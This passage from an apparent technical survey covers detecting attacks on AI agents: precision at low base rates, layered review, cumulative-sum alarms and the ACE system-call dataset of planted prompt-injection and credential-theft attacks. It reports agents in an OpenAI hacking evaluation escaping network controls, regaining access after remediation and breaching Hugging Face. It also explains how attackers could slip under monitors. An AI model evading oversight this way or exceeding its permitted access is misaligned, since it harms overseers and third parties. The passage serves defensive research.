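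Axelsson's example is a small UNIX site with a million audit events and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten events, so one event in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even with perfect recall, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of 66%, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 2%.

He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. He also recalled an old piece of security wisdom, that an intruder should try to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and more likely to be lax. An attacker who can steer an agent could make the people watching it lax in the same way, by having it behave oddly but harmlessly for a week before stealing anything.

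Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that it is still unclear how low a false alarm rate needs to be. For agents, the answer depends heavily on what the detector scores. At 3,500 events per session, 10,000 sessions contain 35 million events, so an event-level detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about 350 false alerts. Grouping related alerts by session reduces the number, but then the operator should calculate precision per session too.

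### Adding a second review

One remedy is to have a slower, more careful reviewer examine every alert. Suppose this reviewer keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Attacks left | Harmless sessions left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% | 100% |
| After the detector | 9 | About 100 | 8% | 90% |
| After the second review | About 8 | About 5 | 62% | 81% |

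Precision rises from 8% to about 62%, while recall falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The second review can only lower recall, because it never examines the attack the detector missed.

The result depends on measuring the reviewer's error rates on sessions that the detector flagged. The harmless sessions among these are the most unusual in the collection, so a reviewer who wrongly judges 5% of ordinary sessions harmful might misjudge 40% of them. About 40 false alerts would then remain, and precision would be 17%.

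The assumption that the reviewer keeps 90% of true alerts may also be optimistic. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) first simulated a language-model judge that recognised 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy cases. A real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognised only 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. With these measured rates, the simulated two-stage system's detection rate fell from 82% to 43% of the rate that judging every step would achieve. A reviewer with the real judge's rates would reduce recall in the table to 0.49, with a precision of about 49%. This comparison is approximate because Dubey's judge assessed agents' mistakes, not attacks.

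The judge and the statistical monitor also failed on different problems. The judge detected every case of an agent abandoning its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, while the monitor detected all the corrupted-context cases in the same collection. Raising an alert when either one flags a case would therefore catch both kinds of failure. Requiring both to agree would discard most of the monitor's correct alerts about corrupted context.

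### What companies found when they reviewed alerts

Google offers a layered review as a service for agents on its own platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service screens the logs statistically, then analyzes the flagged sessions. A further layer examines individual tool calls closely. The service uses records of prompts, responses and tool calls, not host events. It was in private preview when Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* described it.

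In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent to list 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the listing tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or explicitly breaks a policy. The statistical pass flags the session because it contains many repetitive calls. A language model then reads the exchange, identifies it as systematic scraping and reports resource exhaustion, rating the severity as critical and the probability as 95%. It also recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

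The example shows how lightweight statistics can select cases for a compute-heavy model, but neither account includes a recall or false positive rate. An attack with an ordinary number of calls could pass the first layer and never reach the language model. Even with a probability of 95%, the user may have had a legitimate reason to export the catalogue, such as a stock audit.

The data company Snowflake encountered this problem on a larger scale when it reviewed 610 sessions its detector had flagged in internal data.

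| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Most of the flagged sessions were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Reviewers needed the original request and evidence of authorisation to tell the difference. The type of action and the model's confidence were poor substitutes. The confirmed cases included deliberate misuse by users and agents doing more than they were asked. Some were attempts that other controls had blocked.

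Snowflake's detector uses models with written prompts and policies to look for cyber misuse by users. It is not unsupervised, so the figures do not measure how well a learned baseline would perform. Snowflake also warns against treating them as production accuracy, since the detector selected the sessions and the review criteria were conservative. Without the number of sessions the detector passed over, we cannot calculate its recall or false positive rate from this review. Still, an unsupervised detector would probably have the same difficulty with authorised security work, which is unusual as well as suspicious-looking.

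Uber had better results, though it too used language models instead of a learned baseline. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens more than 10,000 agent sessions a day and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which can inspect a tool's source code and check company policy. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be true and 49% to be false. The remaining 17% were real attack behaviour without malicious intent, mostly from Uber's own security testers. Many of the true alerts concerned exposed credentials, which are relatively common at Uber. This may partly explain why its precision was so much higher than Snowflake's.

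On a benchmark of 302 agent tasks, the same system had raised no false alerts. But only 260 of the tasks were benign, so the true false positive rate could still have been as high as 1.2%, or about 115 false alerts in 10,000 sessions. Li and colleagues also used the benchmark to test the system without its first stage. Sending every task straight to the second model raised the share of attacks detected from 67% to about 80%, but it also produced two false alerts, increased costs by 29% and lengthened the average delay.

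Uber's sensor collects agents' logs once an hour, and Li and colleagues found that credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared. They added a simple filter that checks each prompt for passwords and keys before the agent software sends it to a model. The filter correctly identified 206 credentials and raised six false alarms, a precision of 97.2%. When a danger has a recognisable form, a fixed check before the action may be more useful than a sophisticated score computed afterwards.

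### Scoring a session while it runs

A detector that runs after a session ends can use all the evidence and makes only one decision. This is adequate for finding past attacks, and for preventing further damage when sessions are short. But an agent in a six-hour session may first do something harmful after one hour, and the detector could not raise an alarm until five hours later.

Scoring a running session is harder than scoring a completed one because many features grow with time. After one minute, a normal session may have far lower counts than the completed sessions in the baseline, and an attack that has already raised its counts may look like an ordinary completed session. The designer can build separate baselines for sessions after, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 events, or score each window on its own. Separate baselines take the whole session so far into account but need enough recorded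 sessions of each length.

Scoring a session repeatedly also creates more opportunities for a false alarm. As in the earlier calculation, if a session has 35 independent windows, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 30% of benign sessions will raise at least one alarm. To keep the rate at 1% per session, the rate per window would have to be about 0.03%. Real windows are not independent, because a build that looks odd in one window probably looks odd in the next. The operator can avoid modelling this dependence by replaying whole benign sessions, recording the highest score in each and setting the threshold at a quantile of those scores.

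Even an immediate alarm may come too late to prevent harm. In the example log from King and colleagues, the theft of a credentials file took 5.3 milliseconds, so an alarm raised after the read would have to stop the agent almost instantly to prevent the transmission. A second review takes much longer and could outlast the session. The full analysis in Uber's system averaged 29.7 seconds on its benchmark, while the median ACE session lasts 8.8 seconds. Pausing the agent during the review would keep it from finishing first, and would add little delay overall if there are few alerts. In the earlier example, pausing 109 flagged sessions for 30 seconds each would add less than an hour of delay in total across 10,000 sessions.

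### Adding up small deviations

An attack may produce several moderately unusual steps without any single score high enough to trigger an alert. The cumulative-sum rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up such evidence. After each new score *x*, the detector updates a running total:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*),

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* is the score that the rule tolerates at each step. It should lie above the usual benign score but below the scores that the operator hopes to detect.

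With *k* = 2 and *h* = 5, six successive scores give these totals:

| Step | Score *x* | *S* before the limit at zero | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 7, alarm |

The fifth step brings the total to exactly 5, but the total must exceed 5 to trigger the alarm, which happens at the sixth step. A detector that looked only for single scores above 5 would have raised no alarm. Without the limit at zero, the quiet first steps would have left a total of −2, and the total after step 6 would have been only 5, so the alarm would not have triggered. A long period of ordinary work could then build up a large negative total and hide a later attack.

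The rule is slower to detect sudden attacks. When the running total is zero, a single step has to score more than 7 to trigger an alarm. If scores average *m* once an attack starts, the alarm takes roughly *h*/(*m* − *k*) steps, or about three steps for an average of 4. A higher *h* reduces false alarms but lengthens this delay. A patient attacker who keeps every score at or below *k* will never trigger an alarm.

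The scores from a burst of harmless activity also add up. If an agent installs a package and then compiles it, several steps in a row may score moderately high. A formula that assumes independent scores would therefore underestimate the number of false alarms, so the operator should choose *h* by replaying complete benign sessions.

### Tests on live agents

Dubey applied the cumulative-sum rule to agents, using monitors that are unsupervised in the benign-only sense because they were trained only on healthy runs. Their input was a record of each step's text, actions, errors and, where available, word probabilities, rather than host events. Dubey's aim was to detect failures rather than attacks, and most of the failures were introduced at known steps, for example by trapping an agent in a loop or corrupting a tool's results.

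A small recurrent network predicted the record of the next step, and its prediction error was the score. The monitor kept separate running totals for text, word probabilities and actions, and raised an alarm when the highest total passed the threshold. Averaging the three would have diluted a change that affected only one. The threshold was a quantile of the highest totals in healthy runs, so each monitor had a fixed target rate of false alarms.

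The baseline was a memoryless monitor that measured each step's distance from normal steps, allowing for their usual spread. Across 1,002 runs with introduced failures, the cumulative monitor's advantage over this baseline grew with the number of steps remaining after the failure began. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher with at most three steps remaining, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

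Agent runs collected by other researchers left much less time to raise an alarm, because 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first mistake. The cumulative monitor had a respectable AUROC of 0.745, but with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about the same as random alarms at that rate. In the few failures with at least nine steps remaining, the cumulative monitor caught 51%, compared with 17% for the memoryless monitor.

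Dubey also compared 11 monitors at matched false-alarm budgets, but on simulated records with artificial failures. The cumulative monitor detected 71% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and an average lead of 4.6 steps. Dubey draws no conclusions about real deployments from this comparison because the simulator had the signs of each failure built in.

On real runs, thresholds did not transfer well between language models. When Dubey applied a monitor calibrated on agents using Qwen 2.5 to agents using Llama 3.1 on matched tasks, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs and its AUROC was close to chance. After recalibration on the new agents, its AUROC was 0.885. Even without a change of model, the false-alarm rate could be too high for practical use. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures but raised alarms in 11 of 63 healthy runs. A plain check that recalculated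 the agent's stated totals from its tool results caught 60% of the same failures with no false alarms. Such a check works only if the right answer can be calculated, but in those cases the statistical monitor adds little.

### Measuring whether an alarm came in time

Recall counts an attack as detected even if the alarm came at the attack's last step or was a false alarm raised before the attack began. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) propose the early intervention rate to account for timing. They marked the first harmful step in runs of coding agents and defined the rate as the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm came at that step or within the next three. An alarm before the harmful step does not count as early intervention.

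They tested four detectors, none of them unsupervised, on 108 harmful runs and 108 matching harmless ones. StaticGuard looks for 847 text patterns, ConstraintGuard applies 23 kinds of rule, and LLMJudge uses the language model GPT-4.1 mini to check each step. HybridGuard uses the text patterns first and sends uncertain cases to the judge. The last column shows the share of all harmful runs that each detector caught in time, calculated by multiplying recall by the early intervention rate.

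| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |
| ConstraintGuard | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% |
| LLMJudge | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| HybridGuard | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% |

StaticGuard's early intervention rate was no better than the 0.24 expected from flagging every run at a random step, even though its recall looks good. On average, its first alarm came five steps before anything harmful happened. The early intervention rate alone can also mislead, because a detector that caught only one run in a hundred would have a perfect rate if it flagged that run at exactly the right step. The last column avoids this problem.

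Felicia and colleagues tested one set of patterns and one set of rules, which is too little to support their conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time use. The measure also counts only the first alarm in each run, so a correct alarm at step 8 doesn't count if the detector raised a false one at step 2. This is fair if the first alarm stops the agent, but less so if a person can dismiss it and let the agent continue.

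The runs, which language models wrote from descriptions of incidents, are simpler than real sessions. They average about 13 steps, so a margin of three steps is almost a quarter of a run. Three system calls may take less than a millisecond, so a similar measure for host events would need a margin in seconds or tool calls.

The base-rate problem affects LLMJudge too. Felicia and colleagues calculate that its precision is 60% at a prevalence of 8.1%, which they consider realistic. At the prevalence of 0.1% in the earlier example, its precision would be under 2%.

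### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that even a quick alert may not stop an attack. OpenAI later published the dates. Its agents were taking part in hacking evaluations when they reached the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages.

| What the agents did | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gained internet access through Artifactory by 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access | Around the same time |
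| Took control of Artifactory on 26 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a search for reachable services, on 27 June | 1 day |
| Kept that control until an outage on 4 July | Responders to a new alert found the compromise on 5 July | 9 days after the takeover |
| Got around the network controls again from 8 July | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July | 11 days |
| Broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 5 and 9 days after it began |

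OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's conference presentation, the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials, but Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

The June alert came 14 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Responders traced the port sweep to the evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the July alert, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. Sabin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed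 to act on them.

A faster detector would have made little difference in June, when the alert took only a day and the people who did the second review decided against stopping the run. Port sweeps are also less surprising in a hacking evaluation than in most other work, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss. In July, however, OpenAI took 11 days to notice the new activity, and by then the break-in had been over for six days.

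## What system calls show about attacks on agents

ACE, a collection of 4,047 agent sessions by King and colleagues, provides the main direct evidence on whether attacks on agents change their system calls enough to be detectable. All of its results come from agents rather than servers or desktop programs. However, its main detectors are supervised, so their scores show that system calls contain a usable signal but not that an unsupervised detector would find it.

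### How ACE works

In each session, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on one prompt in Claude Code inside a fresh container, with a default limit of three minutes. About half the sessions used one of 31 real third-party tool servers, either unmodified or changed to imitate a compromised package. In the other attacks, harmful instructions reached the agent through a file, a web page, a retrieved document, its stored memory or the user's prompt.

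These routes and their intended effects make up 17 threat models. King and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 kinds by observable effect, such as reading credentials or exhausting the machine's resources, and grouped these into seven families for testing.

Each detector worked with three views of a session. The system-call view has the 57 features described earlier. The transcript view has 29 features, which summarise the prompt, the tool descriptions, the tool calls and their results. The third view combines the two. Language models received the same evidence as text instead of numbers.

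### Which sessions count as attacks

A planted attack does not always take effect, because the agent may never use the tampered tool or may ignore the injected instruction. Most planted attacks therefore come with a rule specifying the evidence that would show the attack took effect. For a credential theft, the rule might require that a process opened the credentials file and then sent data to a particular address.

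| What happened | Sessions | How ACE treats them |
|---|---|---|
| No attack planted | 1,225 | Benign |
| Attack planted, and its rule matched | 1,358 | Malicious |
| Attack planted, but the agent never used the affected tool | 1,002 | Not malicious |
| Attack planted, of a type that leaves no trace in either record | 66 | Not malicious |
| Affected tool used, but the rule did not match | 396 | Left out of scoring |

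These rules give the system-call view an advantage, because a session can qualify as malicious partly through a property of its system calls that the detector then measures. For 70 of the 141 attack designs, the rules use only system calls. Some rules require a minimum count, such as three program starts, and the number of program starts is also one of the detectors' features.

Two checks suggest the advantage is modest. When King and colleagues counted sessions with unmatched rules as attacks, the trained detectors' AUROCs changed by between −0.045 and +0.010. In the second check, they scored only the 239 malicious sessions whose attack shows up in the transcript evidence, where the transcript view should do best. The fine-tuned language models and the pretrained tabular models still did better with system calls on unfamiliar attacks. This check is not conclusive, because the 239 sessions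 include attacks that show up in both records.

### Results on unfamiliar attacks

If sessions are split at random, the training and test data contain the same kinds of attack. On this easier test, the tree-based detector XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.931 from system calls alone. To test unfamiliar attacks, King and colleagues removed each of the seven attack families from the training data in turn, along with benign sessions from the same tool servers. They trained on the remaining sessions, tested on the missing family, and averaged the seven results.

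The credential-theft family, for example, includes direct reads, leaks through logs and redirected network traffic, so a detector tested on log leaks was not trained on the other two. Under this test, XGBoost's AUROC fell to 0.750.

| Detector | Examples of attacks | System calls | Transcript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falco's default rules | None; people wrote the rules | 0.572 | – | – |
| AdaBoost (boosted trees) | Labelled training sessions | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.840 |
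| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Labelled training sessions | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (pretrained tabular model) | Labelled training sessions | 0.777 | 0.633 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-235B (language model) | 14 labelled sessions in its prompt | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fine-tuned language model) | Labelled training sessions | 0.882 | 0.722 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (fine-tuned language model) | Labelled training sessions | 0.922 | 0.688 | 0.791 |

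Every detector with access to both records did better with system calls than with the transcript. This may be partly because 1,176 sessions lack the user's opening prompt. But when King and colleagues scored only sessions with a prompt, the six language models still did better with system calls, so the missing prompts do not explain the whole difference.

Llama's AUROC of 0.922 is the highest, but it probably overstates how well system calls alone reveal attacks. After retraining with most addresses and temporary file names masked, Llama scored 0.759, almost the same as XGBoost's 0.750, which used no names. An AUROC of around 0.75 is therefore a more cautious estimate of how well a supervised detector can identify unfamiliar attacks from counts of system calls.

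Falco normally raises an alarm if any rule matches, which would flag every ACE session. The 0.572 comes from ranking sessions by the number of different rules that matched. By attack family, the result ranged from 0.42 for persistence to 0.78 for resource exhaustion. A few rules helped somewhat to separate malicious sessions from benign ones. For example, connections to unusual ports occurred in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of benign ones. An operator could probably improve on the default result by removing the rules that always match, but King and colleagues did not test a tuned version.

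Checking tools before a session starts was no better. Cisco's mcp-scanner, which searches tool descriptions for suspicious wording, flagged 15.9% of the attacks through tampered servers and 16.3% of the other sessions on those servers. Of the 82 malicious server versions, 52 changed the server's behavior but not its description, so no description scanner could have detected them.

### Performance at low false positive rates

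An operator might cap the false positive rate at 1%. At that cap, on the same subset of tampered servers, XGBoost caught 86% of attacks using both views, and Llama caught 82% using system calls. If 0.5% of sessions were attacks, about a third of either detector's alerts would be real. These results come from the random split, so unfamiliar attacks would probably be harder to detect.

Qwen3-80B, a language model with 14 labelled examples in its prompt, caught 73% of attacks at a false positive rate of 7.3%. When the false positive rate was capped at 1% or 5%, it caught only 0.7%. It had given many sessions exactly the same confidence, so no threshold could catch most of the attacks and keep the false positive rate within 5%. King and colleagues chose all these thresholds using the test sessions, so an operator who set them in advance might do somewhat worse.

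### How much the detectors need to know about attacks

The three Qwen models performed better when the prompt gave them more information about attacks. Their weights stayed fixed, so the improvement came from the prompt. With only instructions to judge a session's system calls, they had an average AUROC of 0.56 on the seven families. Adding written descriptions of possible attacks raised this to 0.66, and adding labelled examples from other families raised it to 0.75.

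None of these models had a learned baseline, so their results do not measure how well an unsupervised detector would perform. The results show that system calls were hard to interpret without some idea of what an attack looks like. Unsupervised detectors may have the same difficulty, because they learn only from normal behaviour.

### A detector trained only on benign sessions

In the experiment closest to unsupervised detection, reported in an appendix, King and colleagues trained an LSTM only on benign sessions to predict the next system call. They followed the design by Kim and colleagues. The LSTM's average AUROC across the seven attack families was 0.517, barely better than chance. A combination of three such networks had reached 0.928 on ordinary Linux programs.

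The LSTM did best on attacks that make the agent write content chosen by the attacker, with an AUROC of 0.680. It scored below 0.5 on prompt injection, persistence and tampering with tools' input formats. The standard errors for each attack family are large, between 0.09 and 0.21, and none of the results is strong evidence that the method works.

King and colleagues tested the LSTM and three other networks on the raw events. They describe only the LSTM as trained on benign sessions alone, but the others did little better, so the lack of attack labels is not the only cause of the poor result.

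| Detector | Input | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, trained on benign sessions only | Raw events in order | 0.517 |
| BERT, a language model, applied to windows | Raw events in order | 0.553 |
| Set Transformer | Raw events, order ignored | 0.576 |
| Set Transformer with more detail about each event | Raw events, order ignored | 0.578 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on summaries | Counts, addresses and temporary file paths | 0.836 |

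King and colleagues conclude that the useful information is in counts and similar totals, and that the order of events adds nothing measurable. They suggest that sequence methods suit long-running server processes better than short agent sessions that use many different tools. Bühler and colleagues also compared agents' runs by resource rather than by process tree, partly because file names stay the same from run to run, while process numbers change.

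The evidence against using event order is weaker than it appears from the table. A few thousand sessions are not many for a network that learns from raw events, and the summaries also contained addresses and file paths that helped Llama. Still, the results give little reason to expect sequence detectors developed for UNIX programs to work on agents without substantial changes.

King and colleagues did not try the obvious experiment of training an isolation forest, an autoencoder or a one-class SVM on the 57 features of benign sessions. The supervised results suggest that these features are a better starting point than raw sequences, so the LSTM's score does not rule out unsupervised detection on ACE. Recording more benign sessions for such a test would be cheap, since model usage for all 4,047 sessions cost about $164.

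*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) studies attacks on the state that an agent keeps about itself. It tests a wider range of methods that learn normal host behaviour, including stide, the stored-sequence method, with windows of six calls and a separate normal profile for each workload. It also tests Unicorn, which compares provenance graphs, and statistical baselines for the size and timing of writes. Some of these baselines pool all workloads and others are specific to one.

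The study measures false positives on ordinary runs that were not used to choose settings or thresholds. It also separates ordinary runs that write to the agent's state from those that do not. Without this separation, a detector that flagged every write would seem good at finding attacks, even though it could not tell a malicious update from the agent saving its own notes.

### Why outliers are a poor guide

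Typical benign and malicious sessions in ACE have nearly the same totals, so a detector that looks for extreme values has little to distinguish them by. In the full comparison, each cell gives the benign value first and the malicious value second.

| Feature | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs started | 7 / 7 | 24 / 26 | 63 / 23,453 |
| Processes or threads created | 30 / 30 | 56 / 91 | 420 / 23,493 |
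| Connections attempted | 29 / 31 | 51 / 67 | 259 / 93,907 |
| `sendto` calls | 24 / 28 | 75 / 74 | 241 / 251 |
| External addresses | 11 / 11 | 13 / 20 | 40 / 41 |
| Paths under `/tmp` | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 37 / 29,961 |
| Files opened | 633 / 674 | 1,832 / 2,482 | 7,652 / 235,186 |

An alarm set at the benign 99th percentile of one feature has a false positive rate of 1%. For every feature in the table, that threshold falls between the malicious 90th and 99th percentiles, so the alarm would catch between 1% and 10% of attacks. Lowering the threshold to the benign 90th percentile would not help much. For programs started, it would flag 10% of benign sessions and only slightly more than 10% of malicious ones.

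The most extreme values probably come mainly from attacks that exhaust the machine's resources, which make up 109 (8%) of the 1,358 malicious sessions. A session that starts 23,453 programs is easy to flag, but a simple process limit would also stop it. A detector that found only these sessions would add little protection against quieter attacks such as credential theft.

Extreme values cannot explain the supervised results either. If a tenth of attacks scored above every benign session and the rest were indistinguishable from benign ones, the AUROC would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. XGBoost's AUROC of 0.750 therefore probably depends on combinations of features whose individual values are ordinary. An unsupervised detector can also find unusual combinations, but agents produce many harmless ones, and it cannot learn from benign data alone which ones indicate an attack.

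### Which attacks show up in system calls

The value of system calls depends heavily on the kind of attack. The table gives the average AUROC of the ten supervised detectors for each kind, sorted by how much better the detectors did with system calls than with the transcript. The results are from the random split because some kinds have too few sessions for a useful held-out test.

| Effect of the attack | Malicious sessions | System calls | Transcript | Both |
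|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks data through a log | 244 | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.970 |
| Corrupts an audit log | 11 | 0.932 | 0.608 | 0.954 |
| Changes the format of a tool's inputs | 85 | 0.844 | 0.672 | 0.867 |
| Makes the agent run injected commands | 264 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.915 |
| Exhausts the machine's resources | 109 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.973 |
| Biases the agent's choices | 29 | 0.701 | 0.687 | 0.834 |
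| Reads credentials directly | 227 | 0.882 | 0.876 | 0.978 |
| Redirects data to another address | 37 | 0.794 | 0.791 | 0.871 |
| Makes the agent write chosen content | 162 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Persists through several stages | 24 | 0.867 | 0.883 | 0.982 |
| Hides instructions in a tool's description | 113 | 0.756 | 0.783 | 0.902 |
| Injects instructions through retrieved text | 53 | 0.703 | 0.906 | 0.927 |

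Log leaks are hard to detect in the transcript because it doesn't show the credentials being read or the log being written. Both events appear in the system calls. Injection through retrieved text is easier to detect in the transcript than in system calls, where it leaves no distinctive trace.

For most other kinds of attack, the difference between the transcript and the system calls is small, and combining them helps more than choosing the better one. Adding system calls to the transcript raised the average score for all 12 kinds, although the gain for attacker-chosen content was only 0.003. For attacks that bias the agent's choices, neither record worked well alone, but together they reached 0.834.

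The benign-only LSTM did not necessarily detect attacks that gave supervised detectors a clear signal. Log leaks make up almost half the malicious sessions in the credential-theft family, and the LSTM's AUROC for that family was only 0.545. The two tests split the data differently, so the gap is not an exact measure of the benefit of labels. It does show that a model of normal call order can miss an attack that leaves a distinctive trace.

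### One agent on a simulated network

In ACE, a local service intercepts all outside traffic, so a connection to an attacker's address succeeds even though nothing is there. On a real network, the address might refuse the connection, respond slowly or trigger retries, each of which would change the counts that the detectors use as features. A detector trained on ACE may therefore need recalibration before it works on agents with real internet access.

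The collection also reflects the behavior of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which never carried out the planted attack for three of the 17 threat models. Those three therefore have no malicious sessions. A more compliant agent might have carried out these attacks, and a more capable one might have carried out others with fewer unusual system calls.

The test on a second agent, the one with the temporary-file problem described earlier, provides some evidence that detectors can transfer. It covers five of the seven families. King and colleagues trained or prompted the detectors for each family with ACE sessions from that same family, so only the agent was new. Llama's average AUROC from system calls was 0.849, about the same as XGBoost's from both views. Llama ranked every command-injection attack above every benign session but scored only 0.605 on credential theft.

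Given both views and two labelled examples per family, Qwen3-80B scored 0.998 on the second agent. Such a high score suggests that the benign and malicious sessions were fairly easy to tell apart. The second collection contains only 13 attack designs and seven benign tasks, far less variety than an agent would meet in ordinary use.

Even on its own agent, ACE measures only what an auditor could find after a session ends. It does not cover attacks spread over several sessions or agents. Some attacks, such as those that signal through the timing of tool calls or hide information in the spaces between words, leave no usable trace in either record, so detecting them would require other evidence, whatever the training method.

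## Detection with and without attack labels

The best score for ranking sessions by suspicion is the ratio *p*⁻(*x*)/*p*⁺(*x*), where *p*⁻(*x*) is the probability of session *x* in an attack and *p*⁺(*x*) is its probability in benign work. A supervised detector can estimate this ratio because it has examples of both attacks and benign work. An unsupervised detector estimates only *p*⁺(*x*) and ranks sessions with lower values as more suspicious, which amounts to assuming that every possible session is equally likely in an attack.

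Three invented kinds of session show the difference.

| Session | Share of benign sessions | Share of labelled attacks | Unsupervised score, −ln *p*⁺ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles an operating system | 0.1% | 0.01% | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Reads credentials, then contacts a new address | 1% | 20% | 4.6 | 20 |
| Plants a job in the task scheduler | 0.01% | 0% | 9.2 | 0 |

The unsupervised detector ranks the harmless build above the credential theft, and training on labelled attacks corrects this. However, the supervised detector gives the scheduler attack the lowest score, because the labelled attacks include nothing like it. A real detector generalises from similar attacks and would rarely give a score of exactly zero, but detection can still get much worse. In ACE, XGBoost's AUROC on system calls fell from 0.931 to 0.750 when the training data did not include the attack family used in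 the test.

### Why labels are scarce for agents

Operators confirm few attacks. Snowflake's reviewers, for example, confirmed only 21 of 610 flagged sessions. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models for log analysis, lists limited labelled data as a standing problem across the field, along with changing log formats.

Labels are coarse even for confirmed attacks. King and colleagues label whole sessions because their rules check evidence from the entire session. If the theft falls in one of a session's 35 windows, copying the session's label to every window mislabels the other 34. Multiple-instance learning avoids this by assuming only that a malicious session contains at least one malicious window. It doesn't guarantee good detection, since the BERT model that scored 0.553 on ACE's raw events used this method.

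Labels for whole runs can still help a detector raise an alarm sooner. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used such labels to train one detector on complete runs and another on only the beginnings of runs. The detector trained on beginnings raised its alarms earlier.

Measured performance also depends on the definition of an attack. When King and colleagues widened it to include planted attacks with no confirmed effect, even in sessions where the agent never touched the planted material, the AUROCs of seven trained detectors fell by 0.08 to 0.18. Many of the added sessions counted as malicious only because someone had prepared an attack.

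Researchers can stage attacks to get more labels, but safety rules make staged attacks artificial. ACE's attacks, for example, could use only invented credentials and reserved addresses. A real attacker has no such restrictions and may adapt to the detector.

### Three detectors on the same messages

Some agents build the screen a user sees by sending a structured message that lists its buttons, forms and data sources. For *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) generated 4,000 such messages, 1,000 of them malicious. In one kind of attack, a button labelled "View invoice" deletes an account. The messages are synthetic and are not host events, but the study compares three kinds of training on the same 18 features and 800 test messages.

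| Detector | Training data | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 3,200 unlabelled messages, a quarter of them attacks | 87 | 28 | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | 2,400 benign messages | 147 | 39 | 0.863 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 3,200 labelled messages | 148 | 3 | 0.952 |

The random forest caught only one more attack than the autoencoder, but it raised far fewer false alarms. If 0.5% of messages were attacks, its precision would be about 43%, compared with 5% for the autoencoder. The 43% estimate is based on just three false alarms, so the data are consistent with a precision anywhere from about 20% to nearly 80%.

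The comparison probably favours the random forest, since all five kinds of attack appear in both its training and test data. A quarter of the isolation forest's training data consisted of attacks, a handicap that most operators would not face.

Uddin and Hajira used some knowledge of attacks to design the autoencoder. Its features include a count of words such as "password" and a score for harmless labels on destructive buttons. They also tried three sizes for its compressed layer and rejected the largest partly because it rebuilt attacks too well, a check that requires attack examples.

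Uddin and Hajira recommend starting with the autoencoder and moving to a supervised model once there are enough labelled incidents. That is sensible, but a false positive rate of 6.5% means about 650 false alerts per 10,000 harmless messages. They consider this rate acceptable for a trial period in which the detector only logs its findings, but too disruptive for blocking.

### A comparison on server logs

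The closest comparison on host data uses text logs instead of system calls. *K⁴* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests supervised detectors and detectors trained only on benign data on three public log collections: HDFS, from a distributed file system, and BGL and Thunderbird, from two supercomputers. Most of the labelled anomalies are faults, not attacks, and none involve agents.

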